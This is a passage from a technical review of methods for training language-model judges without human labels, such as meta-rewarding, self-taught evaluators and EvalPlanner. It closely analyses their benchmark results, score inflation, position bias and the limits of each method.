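| Round 4 | 53.0% | 57.4% | 78.4% | 79.3% |

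On the fixed pairs, four rounds of meta-rewarding raised agreement by 1.5 points over the seed model, or two and a half pairs out of 170. In round 4, meta-rewarding led the control by 4.4 points, or about seven and a half pairs. Each figure has a standard error of nearly 4 points. Meta-rewarding tied with the control in one round and beat it in three, which is mildly encouraging, but the rounds are not independent tests because they build on one another and use the same pairs.

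All the scores are strikingly low. The best judge in the table scored 58.6%, when random guessing would score 50%, even though the pairs were clear enough for GPT-4 to give the same verdict twice. A judge this weak ranked the responses the actor trained on.

The figures are much higher on the self-chosen pairs, where *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* claims its largest improvement, a 12.3-point lead over the control in round 2. By round 4 the lead was 0.9 points. The control had risen from 59.6% to 78.4% without any training on judgments, so a rise on this test can't be attributed to the meta-judge.

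It is also unclear what the test measures, because each judge is tested on pairs it chose itself. A full answer and a badly incomplete one make an easier pair than two decent answers. The EFT step raised agreement on self-chosen pairs by 12.5 points but lowered it on fixed pairs by 4.5 points, so results on this test can differ widely from accuracy on a common set of pairs.

The 79.3% also excludes ties. With ties counted as half, round 4 comes to 64.5% for meta-rewarding and 64.4% for the control. The gap between 79.3% and 64.5% implies that about half of the pairs were ties, presumably because GPT-4 changed its verdict when the order changed.

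### How the meta-judge came to reward high scores

Wu and colleagues found that, before any training on pairs of judgments, their meta-judge preferred the judgment with the higher score 63.0% of the time. That need not be a fault, since the more generous judgment may often have been the more accurate one. After one round of training, the meta-judge preferred the higher score 97.7% of the time. This would be justified only if the stricter judgment were hardly ever right, which is very unlikely.

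The meta-judge's position bias grew at the same time. The judgment in first place won 43.9% of comparisons in the first round and 68.1% in the second. When the two judgments gave the same score, the one in first place won 47.8% in the first round and 87.8% in the second. At 87.8%, at least three-quarters of these pairs must have produced opposite verdicts in the two orders, assuming both verdicts were readable. Judgments with the same score differed only in their reasoning, so by the second round the meta-judge was adding little information about reasoning. The loop's position weights and swapped orders cancel much of the position bias but don't correct a preference for high scores, so the labels largely reflected the score.

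The loop builds its judgment pairs from the response whose 11 scores vary most. Suppose that response contains a factual error, and that nine judgments miss it and give a 5, while two notice it and give a 3. A meta-judge that favors high scores will choose a judgment that gave a 5 and reject one that gave a 3. DPO on this pair teaches the model to overlook the error. The same model is the next round's meta-judge, and learning to write generous judgments may well make it favor them more, though Wu and colleagues did not test why the preference grew so quickly.

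As this account predicts, the judge's mean score on seven responses per prompt from the seed model rose from 4.1 to above 4.7 after two rounds. The responses came from the same model each time, so the increase reflects a more lenient judge rather than better answers.

Leniency is a problem here only because scores are capped at 5. Without the cap it would be harmless, since a preference pair depends only on which response scores higher. For example, a judge might give a good response a 5 in 80% of its judgments and a flawed one a 5 in 40%, with a 3 otherwise. The expected averages are 4.6 and 3.8. If training raises those shares to 97% and 90%, the averages become 4.94 and 4.80, and with 11 judgments per response, both get all 5s and tie more than a fifth of the time. The judge still scores the better response higher on average, but 11 samples are often too few to show it. The jump in ties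 on the human rankings after round 1 fits this pattern.

The judge began to give scores such as 4.5, 4.75 and 4.9, although the rubric allows only whole points. Wu and colleagues noted that these fractions help separate responses near the top of the scale. The fractions may also partly explain why ties on the human rankings fell again in round 2. If so, some of that round's improvement came from scores that broke the rubric.

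To guard against lopsided scores in the EFT data, Yuan and colleagues removed some of the examples with the most common score. Meta-rewarding's pairs of judgments have no such safeguard. One remedy would be to require the stricter judgment to win in a fixed share of pairs, but this would mean overruling the meta-judge.

Judge training stopped after round 2. Wu and colleagues blamed the meta-judge's position bias, which persisted despite their corrections and hindered improvement in the third round. They listed the drift toward high scores as another fault because it made responses harder for the judge to tell apart. Another set of pairs from the second-round meta-judge would mostly have taught the judge to give more 5s.

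### Why agreement with people fell again

After judge training stopped, agreement with the human rankings fell from 66.6% to 63.4% and then 63.0%. The 2024 version of *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* attributes the drop to a shift in the responses being judged. The judge learns from its own model's responses, which move away from human writing during training, so skill at judging them may not carry over to human-written responses.

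The fixed pairs, which the seed model wrote, offer some support. On these pairs, the judge agreed with GPT-4 more in rounds 3 and 4 than in round 2, while on human-written replies it agreed with people less. But the differences on the fixed pairs are within the margin of error, and by then the judge was scoring neither the seed model's responses nor human-written ones in training. No test measured the judge on responses from its own round.

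A simpler explanation is that the response training in rounds 3 and 4 may have eroded a judging skill that nothing was maintaining. The control declined similarly, from 64.1% in round 2 to 60.2% in round 3, so the cause probably involves response training, which both methods share. That would fit either a shift in responses or forgetting. Continuing the judge training with reliable labels would help tell them apart, since it should prevent forgetting but would not make human-written replies more familiar to the judge.

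Chance is a third possibility. If round 2 was a lucky peak, some of the later fall is only a return to the usual level.

The peer-reviewed version drops the sentence saying that the improvement did not last. It says that correlation with human judgment increased notably, which is true of round 2 but not of the final model.

### How much human labeling remains

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* calls its approach unsupervised and concludes that a model can improve itself without human feedback. This is accurate for the four rounds but less so for the whole procedure. As the paper acknowledges, the EFT step depends on human rankings. People also wrote the rubric, and the seed model was already a finished chat model.

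It is unclear how much of the judge's ability comes from the EFT data. Training on that data raised this seed model's agreement with human rankings by only 0.4 points, compared with 13.6 for the larger model that Yuan and colleagues trained from its pretrained state. A chat model may already be able to do most of what it could learn from 1,630 examples. But Wu and colleagues did not run the loop without EFT, so their results can't show that the meta-judge works without it. When Ou and colleagues left EFT out on Qwen3-8B, the responses improved for one round and then got worse.

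### Later tests of judging judgments

The closest independent test appeared three months after meta-rewarding. In *Self-rationalization improves LLM as a fine-grained judge*, Trivedi, Gulati and colleagues (2024) trained a judge without an actor. They first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two public sets of judgments. The model then wrote several judgments of the same response, and they used DPO to train it on pairs of these judgments. The survey by Silva and colleagues lists this method as Self-Rationalization.

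For meta-rewarding, the useful comparison is between the method's three sources of labels: the scores recorded in the training data, a majority vote among the model's judgments, and the model's own 1-to-5 ratings of its judgments. The results below show accuracy on RewardBench and correlation with human scores on BiGGen Bench, a set of graded responses to varied tasks.

| Source of the label | RewardBench | BiGGen Bench |
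|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 68% | 0.49 |
| Recorded scores, at least 2 points apart | 75% | 0.52 |
| Majority vote, at least 2 points apart | 72% | 0.51 |
| The model's ratings of its judgments | 68% | 0.49 |

Training on the model's own ratings left its judging ability unchanged. A majority vote, which also needs no human labels, did better. Trivedi and colleagues looked for the cause and found that the model could not act as a meta-judge and was biased toward judgments with higher scores.

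This is the same bias Wu and colleagues had found, but in a different setup. Here the model rated one judgment at a time, so position could not affect the rating. The prompt told it to look at the reasoning and not to let a high or low score influence the rating, so instructions alone do not seem to remove the bias, at least in Llama models of this size. The bias was also present before any training on pairs of judgments, whereas in meta-rewarding it became extreme only after a round of that training. The comparison is somewhat unfair to meta-rewarding, which compares judgments in pairs and combines the results, and a stronger model might do better in either design.

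A meta-judge's task would be difficult even without such a bias, because a wrong judgment can read well. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judges, examined the explanations that judges gave for verdicts that people disagreed with. In 65.8% of cases, the explanation supported the judge's wrong verdict. A meta-judge that checks for plausible reasoning and a matching score would find little wrong with these explanations. The figure is approximate because a language-inference program assessed each explanation, and human annotators agreed with that program on 72% of a sample.

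*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) used a separate reward model, MetaRM, to score judgments. Its standard recipe combines these scores with a reward for reaching the correct verdict. When that reward was removed, results varied unpredictably across model architectures. This is indirect evidence about meta-rewarding, because in meta-rewarding the judge itself scores the judgments. It suggests that such scores work better as a supplement to a known answer than as a replacement for one.

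Outside training, meta-judges have been used as a second check. *Leveraging LLMs as Meta-Judges* (2025) combined several models' ratings to select good judgments, but tested this on only 350 judgments. It also proposed using such ratings to train judges, which it left for future work. *Beyond Itinerary Planning* (2025), a benchmark of travel-planning tasks, added a meta-judge because its judge sometimes seemed too generous. The meta-judge could lower a grade but not raise one, which rules out the inflation seen in meta-rewarding. It penalized 50 of 1,500 conversations, and a manual check found that it had caught real errors, mostly invented facts. The check covered only those 50, so the number of errors both models missed is unknown.

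*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) goes back to human labels. When the judge and a human rater both reject a text, a meta-judge compares their reasons. A mismatch counts as an error even though the verdict was right, and another model uses these errors to revise the judge's rubric without changing the judge's weights. The meta-judge no longer has to assess reasons without a reference, but someone has to write down the human reasons first.

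## Self-taught evaluators (August 2024) and pairs whose better answer is known in advance

A judge can be trained without a meta-judge if its trainers already know which response it should prefer. *Self-Taught Evaluators* (Wang, Kulikov and colleagues, August 2024), which appeared a month after meta-rewarding, described a way to know this without asking people. A model wrote pairs of responses in which one was meant to be worse, and the researchers kept only the judgments that preferred the other.

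This method trains only the judge, and the responses serve as its training data. The results can therefore show whether a judge improves without human labels, but not how a better judge would affect an actor's responses.

### Changing the question instead of the answer

Asking a model to write a worse response often fails. Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, tried this with GPT-4 while building LLMBar, a test for judges, and most of the responses were either correct or obviously wrong. For another part of the test, they had GPT-4 write a new instruction that resembled the original but asked for something else, and ChatGPT answered the new one. That answer could be fluent and accurate but still be a poor response to the original instruction.

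The same construction can produce training data. Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024), in *OffsetBias*, trained judges on such pairs a month before *Self-Taught Evaluators*, but as a supplement to 268,000 human preferences. Wang, Kulikov and colleagues used them with no human preferences at all. Their procedure has six steps:

1. Select instructions that people have written. These came from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. Mixtral 8x22B, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral, sorted them by topic, and the researchers kept 20,582 that involved reasoning.
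2. Mixtral answers each instruction. This answer becomes the chosen response.
3. Mixtral then writes a modified instruction and a response that suits it but not the original. This becomes the rejected response.
4. The judge sees the original instruction and both responses, in random order, and writes 15 judgments. Those with the wrong verdict drop out, and one of the rest, picked at random, becomes a training item. If all 15 are wrong, the pair drops out.
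5. Fine-tuning trains the seed model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, to reproduce the selected judgments.
6. The trained model becomes the judge for the next round, which starts again at step 4.

Mixtral also wrote the judgments for the first round, and Llama wrote them from the second round on. Each round fine-tunes the original Llama weights, so only the judgments carry over from one round to the next.

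The first response wins in half of the training items, and the second wins in the other half. Without this balance, the judgments that pass the filter could mostly favor one position, and training on them would reinforce the judge's position bias.

### From an instruction to a training item

In one LLMBar pair, for example, the original instruction is to explain the phrase "smaller fish to fry", and the altered one is to explain "bigger fish to fry". The first response says, a little awkwardly, that the phrase refers to dealing with simpler tasks first. The second says clearly that someone with bigger fish to fry has more important things to do. The second response reads better, partly because it describes a real idiom, but it answers the altered instruction instead of the original.

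Suppose that in nine of its 15 judgments the judge notices the mismatch and prefers the first response, while in the other six it prefers the second for its clarity. One of the nine correct judgments becomes the training item. Its input is the judge's usual prompt, with the original instruction and the two responses, and its output is the whole judgment, including the reasoning. The item leaves out the altered instruction, so the judge has to learn to spot the mismatch without it. The six wrong judgments go unused, although each could have been the rejected output in a DPO pair.

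### What the known verdict does and does not check

In meta-rewarding, the model's own preference for high scores determined which judgments counted as good, and training then strengthened that preference. In self-taught evaluators, the label depends on which instruction each response answers, so nothing the judge learns can change it. Judgments with the wrong verdict are excluded from training, even if they are persuasive. The judge also picks the better of two responses instead of scoring them, so it has no scores to inflate.

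People still wrote the instructions and the judge's prompt, and human preferences had shaped the seed model. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) therefore places self-trained judges between evaluation based on human labels and rewards that need no human evaluation.

This construction can also produce wrong labels in two ways. First, the altered instruction may ask for nearly the same thing as the original. For LLMBar, GPT-4 turned a question about why people feel remorse for immoral actions into one about why they feel guilt for unethical behavior, and a good answer to either would answer both. Second, the chosen response may be wrong. In one pair, the chosen response came from a small model and gave the surface area of a cube with sides of length 4 as 144 instead of 96. The rejected response explained how to calculate the surface area of any cube,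 which is arguably more useful than a wrong number.

Zeng and colleagues checked every pair by hand and corrected or discarded the bad ones, including the one about the cube. Park and colleagues had GPT-4 check that the two instructions asked for different things. Wang, Kulikov and colleagues describe no such check, only the filter on verdicts.

That filter removes few bad pairs, because one matching judgment out of 15 is enough to keep a pair. If the judge reaches the constructed verdict with probability p each time, the pair survives with probability 1 − (1 − p)^15, which is 79% for p = 0.1 and 54% for p = 0.05. So even if the constructed order is wrong and the judge is right nine times out of ten, the pair will usually enter the training set, along with one of the incorrect judgments.

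An example judgment printed in *Self-Taught Evaluators* may be such a case. The instruction asks for the difference in percentage between 16,200 and 12,000. Both responses apply the same formula and reach 35%. The judge gives both full marks for accuracy, relevance and clarity, but prefers the first because it says "percentage difference" instead of "percentage calculation". If the pair was constructed with the first response as the better one, this example trains the judge to treat a trivial difference in wording as decisive.

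The method also assumes that practice in spotting answers to the wrong question will help the model spot other faults, such as false claims, skipped steps or excessive length in a response that is on topic. This assumption needs to be tested by experiment.

### Results on RewardBench

On RewardBench, the judge's score rose from 75.4 to 88.3 over five rounds. For comparison, Wang, Kulikov and colleagues trained the same model on human labels from HelpSteer2, a public NVIDIA dataset. About 1,000 annotators rated pairs of responses to 10,681 prompts for that dataset (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024). At least three people rated each response on five qualities, such as helpfulness and correctness, and about half the ratings failed quality checks. Both methods trained only on judgments with the correct verdict, so the main difference was where the pairs and their rankings came from.

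| Training | Overall | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (seed model) | 75.4 | 97.6 | 58.9 | 69.2 | 78.5 |
| Constructed pairs, round 1 | 83.9 | 98.3 | 69.0 | 85.7 | 82.6 |
| Constructed pairs, round 2 | 86.0 | 97.5 | 75.4 | 89.5 | 81.7 |
| Constructed pairs, round 3 | 87.5 | 97.2 | 79.1 | 89.7 | 83.9 |
| Constructed pairs, round 4 | 87.7 | 98.0 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 82.2 |
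| Constructed pairs, round 5 | 88.3 | 96.6 | 84.2 | 91.5 | 81.0 |
| HelpSteer2 labels, round 1 | 85.6 | 96.9 | 70.0 | 88.8 | 86.7 |
| HelpSteer2 labels, round 4 | 87.0 | 94.1 | 77.2 | 91.6 | 85.1 |

The seed model's 75.4 is not quite comparable with the other scores because it includes a fifth category of older test sets, which Lambert and colleagues counted at half weight. The other scores average only the four categories shown. On those four, the seed model scores 76.0, so the gain is 12.3 points instead of 12.9.

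Nearly all of the gain came from two categories. Chat Hard rose by 25.3 points and Safety by 22.3, while Reasoning rose by 2.5 and Chat fell by 1.0. Reasoning gained little even though all the training instructions involved reasoning. RewardBench's Reasoning category consists of math solutions and code, where the better response is the one without a mistake, and training pairs whose responses answer different questions give little practice in finding mistakes.

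Almost two-thirds of the gain came in the first round, when Llama learned to imitate judgments written by Mixtral, so "self-taught" describes the later rounds better. When Llama wrote both the responses and the judgments, one round raised its score to 81.4. This shows that a model can teach itself to judge better this way, but Mixtral's help added another 2.5 points. Wang, Kulikov and colleagues did not report further rounds of the Llama-only version.

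The comparison with human labels is closer than 88.3 against 85.6 suggests, because the second figure comes from a single round. In the first round, human labels did better than constructed pairs, by 85.6 to 83.9. After four rounds, constructed pairs were ahead by 87.7 to 87.0. That lead comes entirely from the Chat Hard category. On the average of the other three categories, the judge trained on human labels for four rounds scored slightly higher than the final judge trained on constructed pairs. A simpler reward model, which outputs only scores and was trained on the same HelpSteer2 labels from the base version of Llama 3 70B, reached 88.8. The self-taught judge came within 0.1 points of that by taking the most common verdict of 32 judgments.

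Some position bias remained. The final judge scored 91.1 on RewardBench when the better response always came second and 85.5 when it always came first, for an average of 88.3. Its position-consistent accuracy must therefore be between 76.6% and 85.5%.

### How much the test resembles the training

The large gain in Chat Hard calls for caution, because about half of the category tests for the kind of fault that *Self-Taught Evaluators* built into its training pairs. Much of Chat Hard comes from LLMBar, and in 226 of the category's 456 pairs, the rejected response answers a similar but different instruction. For 92 of these, GPT-4 wrote the altered instruction using a prompt much like the paper's.

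These pairs also left a lot of room for improvement. In *CARMO* (2024), four models without special training as judges, including GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, scored between 40% and 53% on the largest altered-instruction subset. They scored between 88% and 97% on LLMBar's ordinary comparisons, which are also part of Chat Hard. Most of a 25-point rise in Chat Hard would therefore have to come from the trick pairs, although Wang, Kulikov and colleagues did not report results by subset.

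But the resemblance doesn't explain everything. In the first round, training on HelpSteer2's human labels raised the Chat Hard score by 11.1 points without any altered instructions, slightly more than the constructed pairs did. When the researchers built pairs the same way from coding instructions, the score fell to 55.9. Training on such pairs seems to help only if the instructions also suit the test.

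The rise in Safety is harder to explain because none of the training pairs targeted safety. Most of the rise came in the first round, and training on math problems alone also raised Safety by 10.2 points. The seed model may already have been able to identify requests that deserve a refusal, and training it to judge may have helped it apply that ability.

### Smaller gains on human preferences

Two other tests compare the judge's choices with people's preferences between ordinary responses. The MT-Bench figure is agreement with human votes, excluding ties, and the HelpSteer2 figure is accuracy on the validation set, which was not part of the training data.

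| Stage | MT-Bench agreement | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 position-consistent accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed model | 77.8% | 65.5% | 56.5% |
| Round 1 | 79.0% | 68.4% | 59.4% |
| Round 2 | 78.7% | 69.5% | 58.8% |
| Round 3 | 78.9% | 70.8% | 61.1% |
| Round 4 | 77.5% | 71.4% | 61.9% |
| Round 5 | 78.9% | 71.0% | 60.6% |

The 1.1-point gain on MT-Bench is smaller than the swing between rounds 3 and 4, so it may be noise. The test also left little room to improve. People in the experiments by Zheng and colleagues agreed with one another about 81% of the time, excluding ties, and a version of GPT-4 scored 79.1% on the same test that the self-taught judge took.

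The overall figure may combine gains on some kinds of task with losses on others. From the seed model to round 5, agreement rose from 73.8% to 81.8% on coding questions but fell from 78.8% to 75.2% on roleplay and from 70.0% to 68.5% on writing. Training only on reasoning instructions could well make a judge worse at judging style, but results for single categories moved by several points between rounds, so these declines are only weak evidence of that.

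The 5.5-point gain on HelpSteer2 is more convincing. The validation set has only about 530 pairs, so each accuracy figure has a standard error of about 2 points, but accuracy was above the seed model's in every round. The pairs come from people's ratings of responses by a variety of models, and no one deliberately added faults to the responses. Some of the skill therefore transfers to natural differences between responses, though much less than the RewardBench results suggest.

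The judge improved because it got fewer pairs wrong in both orders, with their share falling from about 26% for the seed model to 19% after round 5. It did not become less sensitive to order, since the share of pairs it got right in only one order rose from 18% to 21%. That share is twice the gap between ordinary and position-consistent accuracy, because such a pair counts half toward ordinary accuracy and nothing toward position-consistent accuracy.

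*OffsetBias* offers the best evidence on why the tests differ. Park and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on human preferences plus two kinds of constructed pairs. In 3,062 pairs, the rejected response answered an altered instruction. In the other 5,442, GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus had written a response with a deliberate fault, such as a false fact or a missing part. They then left out each kind in turn:

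| Training data | LLMBar | HHH Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 81.4% | 88.7% | 80.5% |
| Without altered instructions | 67.2% | 88.5% | 80.1% |
| Without deliberate faults | 77.6% | 83.3% | 77.1% |

Leaving out the altered-instruction pairs lowered the score on LLMBar by 14.2 points but had almost no effect on MT-Bench or on HHH Alignment, a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Leaving out the deliberate faults lowered scores by 3 to 5 points on all three tests. The model was smaller and had also been trained on many human labels, but the pattern fits the results of *Self-Taught Evaluators*. Altered instructions mostly teach a judge to check whether a response answers the question, while a variety of deliberate faults helps more with ordinary comparisons.

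### Other sources of pairs and judgments

Wang, Kulikov and colleagues also tried asking directly for a bad response. After one round, this scored 80.7 on RewardBench, compared with 83.8 for altered instructions. They did not report this comparison on MT-Bench or HelpSteer2, where the results from *OffsetBias* suggest that asking directly might have done better.

"Self-Taught Evaluators" also compares four sources of pairs, again after one round. Two of the four use outside information to decide which response is better, although the paper calls them "synthetic". The math pairs use reference answers to GSM8K problems, and the safety pairs use human preferences that Anthropic had collected.

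| Source of pairs | What sets the order | Overall | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety conversations | human preferences | 79.6 | 55.4 | 87.0 | 78.8 |
| Math problems | checkable answers | 79.3 | 58.8 | 79.4 | 83.0 |
| Coding instructions | altered instruction | 79.4 | 55.9 | 85.3 | 79.7 |
| Reasoning instructions | altered instruction | 83.5 | 70.6 | 84.2 | 81.6 |

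Each source improved the overall score, and the safety and math pairs did best in the categories closest to them. Nearly all of the reasoning instructions' overall lead came from Chat Hard. The math result also shows that pairs made by checking answers are better training for the Reasoning category than pairs made by altering instructions, even with problems this easy.

Mixing constructed pairs with HelpSteer2 pairs added little. The best of five mixtures scored 85.8, against 85.6 for HelpSteer2 alone, and the scores followed no clear trend as the proportions changed.

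Human labels helped more when they improved the judge that wrote the training judgments. The researchers first trained a judge on HelpSteer2, then had it write judgments of the constructed pairs. One round of training on these judgments gave a score of 87.0, compared with 83.9 when Mixtral wrote them. Since the filter kept only judgments with the intended verdict, the difference probably comes from the quality of the reasoning or from which pairs survived the filter. A second round lowered the score to 86.6.

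All these experiments used a seed model with 70 billion parameters that could already judge fairly well. Wang, Kulikov and colleagues list this as a limitation, along with testing only pairwise judging. A loop like self-rewarding, which scores responses one at a time, could not use a pairwise judge without changes.

### Stricter checks in later work

A later Meta project, *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2025), applied the idea to a smaller model that judges answers about images. It started from Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, which wrote both the responses and the judgments. For open-ended tasks such as captions, the model inserted errors into a response, for example by changing the color of an object. For questions with short answers, the most common of the model's 16 answers became the chosen response and a different answer the rejected one.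 These short-answer labels are less reliable because the model's most common answer may be wrong.

Their filter was stricter, because the judge had to reach the expected verdict in both orders. Only 19% of the data passed at first, but 43% passed by the fourth round as the judge improved. Accuracy rose from 38.3% to 53.8% on VL-RewardBench, a test for such judges, but only from 49.9% to 53.9% on another, Multimodal RewardBench. Safety accuracy on the second test rose only from 31.7% to 32.9%, which Lin and colleagues attribute to the lack of harmful content in the training pairs. The large Safety gain in *Self-Taught Evaluators* may therefore have depended on what its seed model had already learned.

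Checking the verdict in both orders doesn't check the reasoning. Lin and colleagues show a judgment that picked the correct answer for its style and missed the transcription error in the other response. They suspect that such cases help explain the surprising finding that labels from the most common answer trained a better judge than labels from reference answers. Another reason was that more judgments passed the filter with labels from the most common answer, and the advantage shrank when both training sets were the same size.

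Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges*, address the other weakness, the unchecked ranking within each pair. They start with responses already labelled for whether they meet a criterion, such as being free of hallucination. DeepSeek-V3.2 then writes a second response that should get the opposite label. DeepSeek-R1 compares the two responses in both orders, and the pair is kept for training only if both verdicts match the intended labels.

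Adding these pairs raised the average macro-F1 of a judge based on Qwen3-8B from 87.9 to 90.4 over six criteria. Macro-F1 weights the two labels equally. The judge scores single responses, as self-rewarding does, so training on pairs can also help with that kind of judging. But the judge is no longer self-taught, because the method needs labeled responses to start from and two much larger models to write and check the new ones.

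## Judges trained to plan and reason (January to May 2025)

The self-taught evaluators learned only from judgments that reached the known verdict, and their prompt listed the same qualities to consider for every task. *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge* (Saha, Li and colleagues, 2025), which Meta released in January 2025, introduced a method called EvalPlanner. Its judge writes its own plan for each task, and its failed judgments become the rejected outputs in DPO pairs. In May, another Meta project, J1, trained judges on the same responses with GRPO instead.

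### A plan, its execution and a verdict

EvalPlanner's judge works in three steps. It writes a plan for evaluating responses to the instruction, carries out the plan on two responses, and gives a verdict. Saha and colleagues express this as a formula for the probability of a verdict y, given an instruction x and responses a and b:

p(y | x, a, b) = Σ_z Σ_e p(z | x) · p(e | z, x, a, b) · p(y | e, z, x, a, b)

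Here z is a plan and e is an execution of it. The first factor depends only on x, because the judge should plan how to evaluate responses before seeing any. The sums run over all possible plans and executions, which are too many to enumerate, so the method uses samples.

The prompt doesn't specify what form the plan should take. For one coding problem, the plan lists test cases, including invalid inputs. For a geometry problem, it starts by solving the problem. A third instruction asks for the name and type of a restaurant, given a text about a French pub called The Phoenix. The plan is to check that a response gives both attributes, with the correct values and nothing extra, and it includes a reference answer that gives the type as "French pub". One response adds the location and price range, while the other gives only the name and type. The judge criticizes both for writing "pub" without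 "French", which is a doubtful complaint. It then correctly prefers the response without the added details. In training, this judgment would count as entirely good, because EvalPlanner checks only the verdict.

The known verdicts come from two sources. For 17,588 instructions, Saha and colleagues reused the pairs from *Self-Taught Evaluators*, in which the rejected response answers an altered instruction. For 4,141 problems from the public MATH dataset, Mixtral wrote several solutions. Solutions with the correct final answer became chosen responses, and those with a wrong answer became rejected ones. Saha and colleagues call all the pairs synthetic, but the math labels depend on MATH's reference answers.

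Training then goes as follows:

1. The seed model, a version of Llama with 70 billion parameters, writes five plans for each of 5,000 instructions, half of them from MATH.
2. It carries out each plan eight times, four times with the responses in each order. This makes 40 judgments per instruction.
3. For each plan and each order, every judgment with the correct verdict forms a preference pair with every judgment with the wrong one.
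4. Fine-tuning trains the seed model on one correct judgment per instruction, picked at random.
5. A first round of DPO trains the fine-tuned model on the preference pairs.
6. The resulting model writes new plans and judgments for the remaining instructions, about 16,700, and a second round of DPO trains it on pairs of those.

### Why these pairs cannot teach planning directly

In the formula that Saha and colleagues give for building pairs, the chosen and rejected judgments share the same plan. That limits what DPO can learn from them. A language model writes the plan first, so the log-probability of a whole judgment is the sum of two terms:

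log π(z, e, y | q) = log π(z | q) + log π(e, y | z, q)

Here q is the judge's prompt. DPO compares how much training has raised the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected outputs. Both outputs begin with the same plan after the same prompt, so any change in the plan's log-probability affects both equally and cancels. For example, if training raises the plan's log-probability from −60 to −57, both outputs gain 3 and the loss does not change. These pairs can therefore train the judge to carry out a given plan correctly, but not to generate one plan rather than another.

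Plans that always or never lead to a correct judgment contribute no pairs to DPO. If k of the four judgments for a plan in one order are correct, the four form k(4 − k) pairs, which is four when two are correct, three when one or three are, and zero when all or none are.

Any improvement in the plans must therefore come from elsewhere, most likely from fine-tuning. Fine-tuning trains the model on whole judgments with correct verdicts, and a good plan produces more of those. If the random pick is uniform, a plan with seven correct judgments is seven times as likely to enter the training set as a plan with one. DPO may also change the plans indirectly, since the same weights produce plans and executions, but it has no labels to steer that change toward better plans. Saha and colleagues also chose checkpoints by their accuracy on held-out pairs, which would favor a model that planned better.

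Saha and colleagues write that their pairs teach the model to plan better, and in one place they describe the chosen and rejected judgments as differing in both plan and execution. The plan terms would not cancel if the judgments in a pair had different plans, but the formula requires them to share one. Having one fixed model carry out plans written before and after training could show whether the plans improved, but Saha and colleagues report no such test.

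The plans are also less independent of the responses than the first formula suggests. The seed model writes a plan from the instruction alone, but the trained judge's prompt includes both responses from the start. The judge could therefore write a plan that suits the response it already favors.

### What raised the score on RewardBench

EvalPlanner training raised the RewardBench score of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct from 84.0 to 93.9 and that of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct from 85.4 to 93.8. The leaderboard listed a self-taught evaluator at 90.0. The closest competitors, LMUnit at 93.4 and Skywork-Critic at 93.3, had each trained on about 80,000 pairs, compared with 22,000 for EvalPlanner. EvalPlanner's lead over them is about the size of the sampling error, so its smaller training set is more impressive than its rank.

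Adding a second round of DPO raised the score more than adding data did. One round on 5,000 pairs of responses gave 92.3, and one round on all 22,000 gave 92.5. Splitting the 22,000 pairs across two rounds gave 93.9, perhaps because the second round used judgments from a better judge.

To find out which parts of the method helped, Saha and colleagues trained smaller versions on 2,500 math problems:

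| Training | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| None (Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct) | 84.0 |
| Verdicts only, without written reasoning | 86.2 |
| Fine-tuning on plans, executions and verdicts | 86.8 |
| The same, followed by DPO | 90.5 |

Learning to write out the reasoning added only 0.6 points over learning the verdict alone. DPO added 3.7, so most of the gain came from contrasting correct judgments with wrong ones. No version used DPO without plans, so it is unclear whether planning was necessary. The form of the plan affected the score, which was 86.8 with free-form plans, 84.8 with plans limited to verification questions, and 83.9 with plans limited to a list of criteria. The 86.8 matches the score of the fine-tuned version in the table.

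The self-taught evaluators improved most on test pairs that resembled their training pairs, which raised doubt about whether their gains would carry over to other kinds of pairs. These small versions of EvalPlanner help address that doubt. Training on math pairs alone, without any altered instructions, raised EvalPlanner's score from 70.2 to 79.8 on Chat Hard and from 82.8 to 90.1 on Safety. Training on the same number of WildChat instructions gave slightly higher scores, 82.9 and 91.7, but math had a 4-point advantage on Reasoning. Checkable answers in one field can evidently improve judging in others, at least for a 70-billion-parameter model that already judges well.

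### Three harder tests

Scores on RewardBench were nearly at the maximum by early 2025, so Saha and colleagues added three tests with more room for improvement. In JudgeBench, the judge compares answers to difficult questions in knowledge, reasoning, math and coding. They used its 350 pairs of answers from GPT-4o. *RM-Bench* (2024) tests whether a judge can detect small differences in content and avoid being swayed by style. FollowBenchEval, which Saha and colleagues built, has 205 pairs of responses to instructions with up to five constraints, such as a word limit. Only one response in each pair meets every constraint. The same model wrote both, so their style does little to show which one it is.

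They reported position-consistent accuracy on these tests. A judge that guessed independently in each order would score 25%, so scores near 50% are well above chance.

| Judge | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | FollowBenchEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 84.0 | 64.9 | 50.3 | 44.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 85.4 | 69.5 | 48.6 | 52.2 |
| Self-taught evaluator | 90.0 | 73.6 | 48.3 | 46.8 |
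| Skywork-Critic | 93.3 | 74.1 | 57.1 | 52.2 |
| EvalPlanner from Llama 3.1 | 93.9 | 80.0 | 50.9 | 56.6 |
| EvalPlanner from Llama 3.3 | 93.8 | 82.1 | 56.6 | 65.4 |

The self-taught evaluator scored no higher on JudgeBench than either Llama model did without judge training. EvalPlanner improved on its starting model by 8.0 points when trained from Llama 3.3, but by only 0.6 when trained from Llama 3.1, with a standard error of nearly 3 points on each score. The two EvalPlanner judges differ by 5.7 points on JudgeBench but only 0.1 on RewardBench.

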